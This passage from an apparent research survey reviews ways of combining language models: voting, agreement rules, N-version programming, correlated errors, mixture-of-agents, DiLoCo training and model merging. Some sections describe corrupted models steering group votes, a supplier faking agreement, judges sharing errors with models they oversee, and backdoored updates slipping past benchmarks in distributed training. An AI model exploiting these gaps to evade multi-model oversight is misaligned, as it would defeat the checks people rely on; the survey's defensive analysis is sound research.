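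The token-by-token rules returned a response to every request in the medical test. The minimum rule can abstain, however, when a company's interface reveals only each model's most likely next tokens, because the models' lists may have no token in common. The evidence that these rules are safe comes from experiments, not a proof. In every experiment, the researchers built the sources themselves, often using the same model or the same examples. Sources collected independently might share less of the useful behaviour, or might share a harm that nobody noticed. Nobody has tested the method against a supplier who knows the agreement rule and adapts a source's data to it. Narang and colleagues add that one supplier could pose as several and so create false agreement.

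### When most of the models are hostile

Voting on finished answers can't protect a group of models when most of them are corrupted. Suppose three models answer X and two answer Y. The votes are the same whether the two are corrupted and X is right or the three are corrupted and Y is right, so any rule that uses only the votes must fail in one of these cases. *The Consensus Trap* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that treat all models and all answers alike.

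Their alternative also uses the models' reasoning. Five models take turns adding short passages to one shared answer, so a model that spots an error can correct it before the answer is finished. The group writes several answers this way and then votes on them. In the tests, some models received a private message claiming that a particular wrong answer was correct.

When three or four of the five models received the message, taking turns was on average 25.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary voting across five language models and six sets of maths and logic problems. The largest gain was on a task that involved tracking objects as people swapped them, where the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.8% to 89.1%. When only one or two models received the message, the average difference was 0.1 points, but some losses were large. On one set of maths problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5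 Coder 32B fell from 81.2% to 64.1% when two models received the message.

The corrupted models were more misled than hostile, and they mostly followed good reasoning once it was written down. In a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, each turn by a model with the ordinary prompt moved the shared answer toward the correct one about seven times as far as a corrupted model's turn moved it back. A model trained to defend the wrong answer might ignore good reasoning and use its turns to undo every correction. A stronger instruction to choose the wrong answer gave broadly similar results, although the size of the gain varied between models.

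Liu and colleagues kept each corrupted model's instruction fixed and used problems with answers the models could check. They left adaptive attackers, open-ended tasks and models that use tools to later work. An agent that manages a company's files, for example, may take hundreds of actions that are each harmless enough for every model in the group to approve but together do serious damage. The agreement rules tested so far check one token, passage or answer at a time, and no experiment described here measures how well they limit harm that builds up over many actions.

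## Surveys of shared errors and tests of combining language models' answers

The gain from a vote depends on how often the voters are wrong together, and no theorem gives that rate. Software engineers needed to know it long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a system runs them all and follows the majority. The method promised reliability by assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

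### Programs written by different people

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

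Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Voting would still have helped a lot. An average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. The published counts imply that a majority of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37, compared with about 1 if failures were independent.

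If we treat the programs as equally reliable, the error correlation ρ behind this shortfall was only about 0.02 between any two of them. By the formula for the effective number of voters, three such programs are worth 2.9 independent ones. But when failures are this rare, independent programs almost never fail together, so even a small overlap accounts for nearly all the failures of the vote.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which causes errors when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults occurred in programs from both universities.

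### The dispute over the 1986 experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson's own defense of their work, quotes the objections at length. The critics argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed no strict development method and had tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow varied solutions. They also cited an experiment at UCLA, their own university, that had found few identical faults.

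Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was a mistake, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study hadn't tested whether failures were independent. A NASA experiment that did test this also rejected independence. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics worked on it.

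I think Knight and Leveson were more convincing than their critics, partly because they concluded only that failures were not independent for this one problem. Their figures also show that voting made failures much rarer. The critics may still have been right that a stricter development method reduces shared failures, since nobody had compared methods on the same problem.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability life-critical systems need. Knight and Leveson give the standard for critical aircraft systems as no more than one failure in a billion hours. A joint failure that happens once in a billion inputs would almost certainly not appear in a million tests.

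### Programs written by language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using AI coding agents in place of students. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

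On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. That is a threefold improvement, compared with roughly nineteenfold for the students' programs. Yet 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

These totals are very close to what we would see if 18 of the 48 programs shared a fault that made them fail on the same 420 or so inputs, and other failures rarely coincided. A group of three would then fail only if it contained at least two of the 18, so 11,890 groups would have no failures and the average across all groups would be 131. If this is roughly what happened, voting removed almost all the failures peculiar to one program, but it lowered the chance of ending up with the shared fault only from 38% to 31%.

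Changing the programming language made little difference. Shape of Code counts joint failures within each language and finds 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust, out of 429 in total. Two or more programs in every language must therefore have failed on at least 416 of the same inputs. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification but saw no ambiguity behind their students' shared faults.

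Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, looked at a wider range of tasks: 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. A single program passed all of a problem's tests 88% of the time on average, and a majority of five did so 91% of the time. The researchers judge such gains by

effectiveness = (vote's reliability − members' average reliability) / (reliability if failures were independent − members' average reliability)

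An effectiveness of 1 means that voting worked as well as it would have if errors were independent. Groups of three reached 0.43 and groups of five 0.44, but groups written by a single model stayed below 0.3. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt.

The independence baseline treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard, so part of the shortfall may come from hard tests that most programs fail for different reasons. The vote would be no more reliable in that case. But the researchers also read the code and found that even different patterns of failure often had the same root cause.

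### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) surveyed far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and Hugging Face's. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong.

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random wrong choices |
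|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. On HELM, their fitted formula predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on more than 99% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

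Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If models that err choose the three wrong options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two erring models that choose independently will agree 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the rate, because two models that both give the true answer would count as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most, since they make few other errors, and could explain some of their extra agreement.

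The agreement rate also differs from the voting-theory correlation ρ, which depends on whether two models fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong.

| | Questions both get wrong | Same wrong option on those | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall independently, but each question has one irresistible wrong option | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| Errors fall on the same questions, but the models never choose the same wrong option | 200 | 0% | 1 |

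Putting 0.6 into the formulas in place of ρ would therefore be a mistake. The agreement rate matters instead because wrong votes do more harm when they gather on one option. If three of seven models choose the right answer, they lose the vote when the other four all choose the same wrong option, but win it when those four split two and two.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct the overall similarity of two models for their accuracy, whereas Kim and colleagues drop every question that either model answers correctly. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so agreement at that level is not evidence of similarity. Goel and colleagues' measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers count as more alike than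 two that confidently disagree. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the trend doesn't depend on one particular measure.

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark that mistake as correct. When Kim and colleagues used HELM models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

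### Shared errors in forecasts and marks

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. Two studies from 2026 instead measure shared errors in numerical judgments. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The average correlation between errors across pairs of models was 0.77, and Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

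This correlation is much weaker evidence of shared error than it looks, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each answers 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the events happen, the outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to each error and the noise adds 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29 = 0.86. A better sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points. All three models are also old by now.

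In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, and compared their marks with the official ones. The raw error correlations, 0.90 to 0.93, were again inflated, because the human mark is a term in every model's error. Controlling for the human mark reduced them to between 0.74 and 0.78. On the 608 assignments kept for testing, all three models erred in the same direction 63% of the time, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

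The variance formula for correlated votes implies that averaging three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.76 leaves 84% of the error variance, compared with a third if the errors were independent. Consistent with this small predicted gain, the average mark was statistically indistinguishable from the best single model's at every university. Averaging also couldn't correct a bias that all three models shared. They bunched their marks toward the middle, giving the weakest work about 12 points too much and first-class work about 12 too little.

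Some of the measured error may come from the human markers. In earlier studies of similar work, the correlation between two human markers was as low as 0.47. If a marker misjudges an essay and all three models judge it well, the models appear to share an error, and controlling for the human mark doesn't remove this effect. Marker error can't explain all of the measured error, since the models' marks were also much less spread out than the human marks.

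Averaging did have one practical use. The best model differed between universities, but the average came close to the best one at every university, so a university that hadn't tested the models on its own essays could use the average instead of guessing which model to trust.

### A vote among fifteen models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* combined the votes of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The vote scored 0.843, while its best member, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. As evidence of shared errors, the paper reports that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

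This figure may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing among three wrong options would average 67% by chance, and a question that only one model got wrong would count as 100%.

The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is not evidence for its conclusion that the group "knows" the answer, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions. The paper also concludes that no unsupervised rule for combining votes can recover the answer, but the failure of a plain majority vote doesn't rule out better rules, such as giving more weight to models that tend to agree with the others.

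Unequal accuracy probably explains much of the result. The 15 models' accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, with an average of 0.746. The vote beat that average by almost ten points and outperformed 11 of the models, but it scored below each of the top four. Those four had one vote each, as did models that were wrong four times in ten. A vote among only the top four would be a fairer test of whether shared errors make voting useless.

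The benchmark also groups models by how often they choose the same option, and the four strongest end up close together. The paper correctly attributes this to shared competence, but high accuracy makes it almost unavoidable. Models with accuracies of 0.905 and 0.869 must both be right on at least 77% of questions, so they must agree on at least that many. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both try to exclude this kind of agreement.

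### One model writing from several drafts

Voting requires answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most advice. Mixture-of-agents avoids this problem by having several models each write a draft and another model, the aggregator, read all the drafts and write the final answer. The process can run in layers, with each layer's answers serving as drafts for the next.

The aggregator can keep a correct detail that appears in only one draft, which a vote would discard. It can also adopt a mistake because the draft containing it is well written. The guarantees for voting and averaging don't apply, so the quality of the result depends on how well the aggregator judges the drafts.

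*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested the simpler alternative of taking all the drafts from the single best model. The model samples its tokens at random, so its drafts differ. In many tests this did better than mixing drafts from different models, because adding other models often lowered the average quality of the drafts, and the extra variety didn't make up for it. Krogh and Vedelsby's formula for averages contains the same trade-off between quality and variety.

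The programming studies seem to favour mixing, but they use an easier standard. Nogueira and colleagues compare a vote with the average of its members, and Ron and colleagues compare average groups with average single programs. The Colombian vote was also a success by that standard. The pool may already contain a better program, as it did in 1986, when six of the 27 programs never failed. Voting is still worthwhile if nobody can tell in advance which programs are better.

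Nogueira and colleagues' finding that mixed groups have an advantage is also compatible with the success of drafts from one model. Effectiveness measures how much of the possible gain a group achieved, regardless of how good the group was to begin with. If one model solves 95% of problems and always repeats its own mistakes, a vote among its programs has an effectiveness of zero, but it would still beat a mixed group that improved from 88% to 91%.

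The medical-question test by Turkmen and colleagues, also from 2026, gives better support for combining models. Five complementary models beat the best single one by 0.8 points. Unlike in the Colombian vote, the group was small and selected, and the researchers had thousands of questions with known answers to guide the selection. The advantage disappeared when all 12 models took part.

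## Reports from full-scale training and released models

Votes and shared drafts combine models that are already trained. Developers also combine copies of a model while they are still training it, and some released models are averages of several trained versions. Most of what is known about this comes from the developers' own reports, and outsiders usually can't check the figures.

### How DiLoCo works

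In ordinary large-scale training, called data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and the groups average their gradients after every step. This takes very fast links, and one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method for groups of chips with slow links between them. Each round has four steps:

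1. Every worker (a group of chips) copies the shared parameters.
2. It trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, usually for 500 steps.
3. The workers average their changes, each measured as the old parameters minus the new ones.
4. An outer optimiser treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters.

Suppose a shared parameter is 1.00 and four workers move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.88. The average decrease is 0.08, so FedAvg would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, and with an outer learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9, it lowers the parameter by 0.106 in the first round. If the average decrease is 0.08 again, momentum from the first round increases the second step to 0.152.

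The main test used a language model with 150 million parameters. All the runs in the table continued from the same partly trained model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| | Data used | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, averaging gradients at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight workers, averaging every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
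| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than the run that averaged at every step, while communicating 500 times less often. Client drift did little harm, even when each worker trained on text about different topics. The final perplexity was then 15.02, compared with 15.08 when the text was split at random. But the workers still shared one objective, predicting the next token of web text.

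DiLoCo differs from ordinary training in two ways, because it trains copies of the model separately and also adds an outer optimiser. Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, report that DiLoCo beats AdamW, the standard optimiser, even with a single worker and so no copies to combine. On a model with 160 million parameters, it reached AdamW's final loss in up to 6.3% fewer steps. They think this explains why DiLoCo with many workers can match ordinary training. If so, training the copies separately may worsen results, with the better optimiser making up the difference. A fairer control would use the same outer optimiser in both runs.

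### Training without waiting for every copy

DiLoCo's workers have to wait for each other at the end of each round. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this wait. It divides the parameters into 24 fragments and synchronises one per step, in rotation. The workers, which the paper calls learners, keep training while a central program, the syncer, collects their versions of the fragment, merges them and sends back the result.

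The syncer needs a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, to report. In most experiments the quorum was one, and other learners had a short grace period to join. A test that trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners on chips of different speeds shows why the grace period matters.

| | Time spent on useful work | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
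| Quorum of one, no grace period | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one with a grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace period, the syncer often merged an update from only one learner. Chips were never idle, but the model was much worse.

Learners that have done more work count for more. Each learner's weight is

tokens × (tokens / steps)

counted since it last received that fragment. If a learner loses half its chips, it processes half as many tokens per step, so over the same number of steps its weight falls to a quarter.

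The learners' updates were nearly perpendicular, like the task vectors of public checkpoints, so a plain average of eight is only about 35% as long as a single update. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the merged update as long as a typical single one. With 16 learners, using this rule for everything except the token embeddings raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6. TIES and Iso-C did worse than either kind of averaging, perhaps because they were designed for models that train apart for much longer and on different data.

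### Which results are simulated

The most striking figures for Decoupled DiLoCo come from simulation. One simulation assumes 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so a chip fails every 26 seconds on average. With eight learners, the system would spend 88% of its time on useful work. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post announcing the method, Douillard (2026) compares this with 27% for data-parallel training. The 27% matches the paper's figure for a system that can't continue without its failed chips. The paper gives 58% for a system that can, which is a fairer comparison. The post's bandwidth figures, 0.84 gigabits per second against 198, are also simulated.

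The benchmark scores come from customised versions of Gemma 4 that Google trained. In some runs, software removed chips following a simulated failure schedule. The table compares data-parallel training with Decoupled DiLoCo using eight learners.

| Parameters and training tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: decoupled | Vision: data-parallel | Vision: decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
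| 5 billion, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion, 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| The same, with simulated failures | 69.7 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 58.6 |

The paper's description of the two methods as equal at every scale is fair for text, but in the three shorter runs data-parallel training did better in 18 of the 21 comparisons on individual vision tests. The gap disappeared in the longer runs, which are closer to how developers train models they release.

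Small differences here are hard to interpret without repeated runs. After identical further training, the 5-billion-parameter models scored 23.8 on maths problems with data-parallel training, 35.4 with Decoupled DiLoCo, and 28.7 with Decoupled DiLoCo and simulated failures. It would be surprising if decoupling raised the score by about twelve points and failures lowered it by about seven, so much of the difference is probably noise. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than data-parallel training.

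Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, with 2 to 5 gigabits per second between sites. The post says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The paper puts the difference at more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning data-parallel training across regions would arrange more bandwidth first.

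Neither document gives benchmark scores for the 12-billion-parameter model. The post's near-equal averages, 64.1% and 64.4%, are for Gemma 4 models. So the run is good evidence that the system works over ordinary links between data centres, but the evidence on quality covers only models of up to 9 billion parameters. In all these runs, one company owned every learner and trained them toward the same objective.

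### Merging experts in released models

Developers also merge finished expert models, and here the main benefit may be organisational. Cohere's report *Command A* (2025) describes how separate teams trained expert models for areas such as code, maths, languages and safety. All the experts started from one model that could already follow instructions. Cohere merged them after supervised fine-tuning, trained a second set of experts from the merged model using preference data, and merged those too.

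Both merges were plain weighted averages, with weights found by manual search. More complex methods, including task vectors and SLERP, brought no significant improvement. This agrees with Hitit and colleagues' results on public checkpoints, and it comes from a developer with a strong reason to look for a better method.

In Cohere's merges, raising one expert's weight usually helped in its own area, but the damage in other areas was hard to predict. Cohere left out one expert at a time to find those that made the others worse. Even small formatting differences in their training data could make the experts interfere with each other, and giving every expert a little data from the other areas helped. The best reasoning experts sometimes produced worse merges than weaker ones. That fits the argument that an expert can train too far to merge well, although Cohere doesn't isolate the cause.

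Merging took little compute, but testing was the bottleneck because the team tracked 500 metrics. Cohere then trained the merged Command A model further to repair problems that merging had introduced, and reports that this stage did the most to make its answers safe and helpful. The released model's safety is therefore weak evidence that merging preserves safety training.

The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes splitting one model into four copies near the end of pre-training, training each copy on different data for a few hundred steps, and averaging their weights.

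| | Before the split | Best copy on that test | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 65.77 | 67.04 | 67.58 |
| BoolQ | 71.28 | 78.47 | 76.82 |
| PIQA | 75.57 | 76.50 | 76.55 |
| SIQA | 47.29 | 50.97 | 51.23 |
| TriviaQA | 36.61 | 40.07 | 40.18 |

The averaged model beat every copy on four of these five tests, which the developers attribute to "symbiotic relationships" between the copies. But its mean score over the five tests was 62.5, only 0.1 points above the best copy's 62.4. The model before the split scored 59.3, so the best copy already had nearly all the improvement. Averaging did spare the developers from having to choose among the four copies, two of which were clearly worse. To show that splitting was worthwhile, they would need to compare the averaged model with one model trained on all four sets of data for the same total number of steps.

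*Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports more mixed results for a 35-billion-parameter model made by averaging two experts equally. The merged model beat both parents on two tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), scored between them on a third, and did slightly worse than the stronger parent on a fourth. Its developers describe merging as a way to balance capabilities rather than improve all of them. This seems to fit the published results better than the claim that a merge combines the best of its parents.

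### Averaging checkpoints from one run

Some developers average checkpoints from a single pre-training run. This mainly smooths out noise in the training steps, since the checkpoints are not separately trained models. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart. The report says the average was consistently better than any of the six.

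The benefit of averaging checkpoints depends on what else reduces the noise, such as a falling learning rate. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that averages scored higher than single checkpoints for most of a 25-trillion-token run, but the gap nearly closed as the learning rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens. The developers still chose an average as their final base model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports small gains in German from merging, but the developers kept the unmerged checkpoint.

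Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Extra-Merge* that successive averages lie almost on a straight line, so they extrapolated along that line until the loss stopped improving. This lowered the loss for models with up to 2 billion parameters and raised benchmark scores for one with 12 billion.

The line is weaker evidence of structure than they suggest. It accounts for over 94% of the variation among five successive averages of eight checkpoints each. But neighbouring averages share seven of their eight checkpoints, and the same calculation gives about 96% for a random walk in many dimensions with no preferred direction. The drop in loss is better evidence that the direction is useful.

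### Runs with independent contributors

Training by parties that don't trust each other is much harder, because a contributor may lie about its work or send a harmful update. Decoupled DiLoCo's rules are for learners that fail by accident. A learner that overstated its token count tenfold would multiply its weight by 100. If one of eight equally weighted learners sent an update 1,000 times as long as the others', the merged update would be about 126 times too long, although that learner's direction would still count for only one eighth. Byzantine-robust rules can limit such damage, but they can't reliably distinguish hostile contributors from honest ones with unusual data.

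The Decoupled DiLoCo paper cites Covenant-72B, a 2026 project by Lidin and colleagues to pre-train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with "trustless peers" (participants who don't have to trust each other). A good benchmark score from such a run would show that the contributions were useful on the whole, but it wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because ordinary benchmarks don't trigger backdoors. To test for backdoors, organisers would have to let some participants attack the run on purpose and then report how many of the attacks their checks caught.
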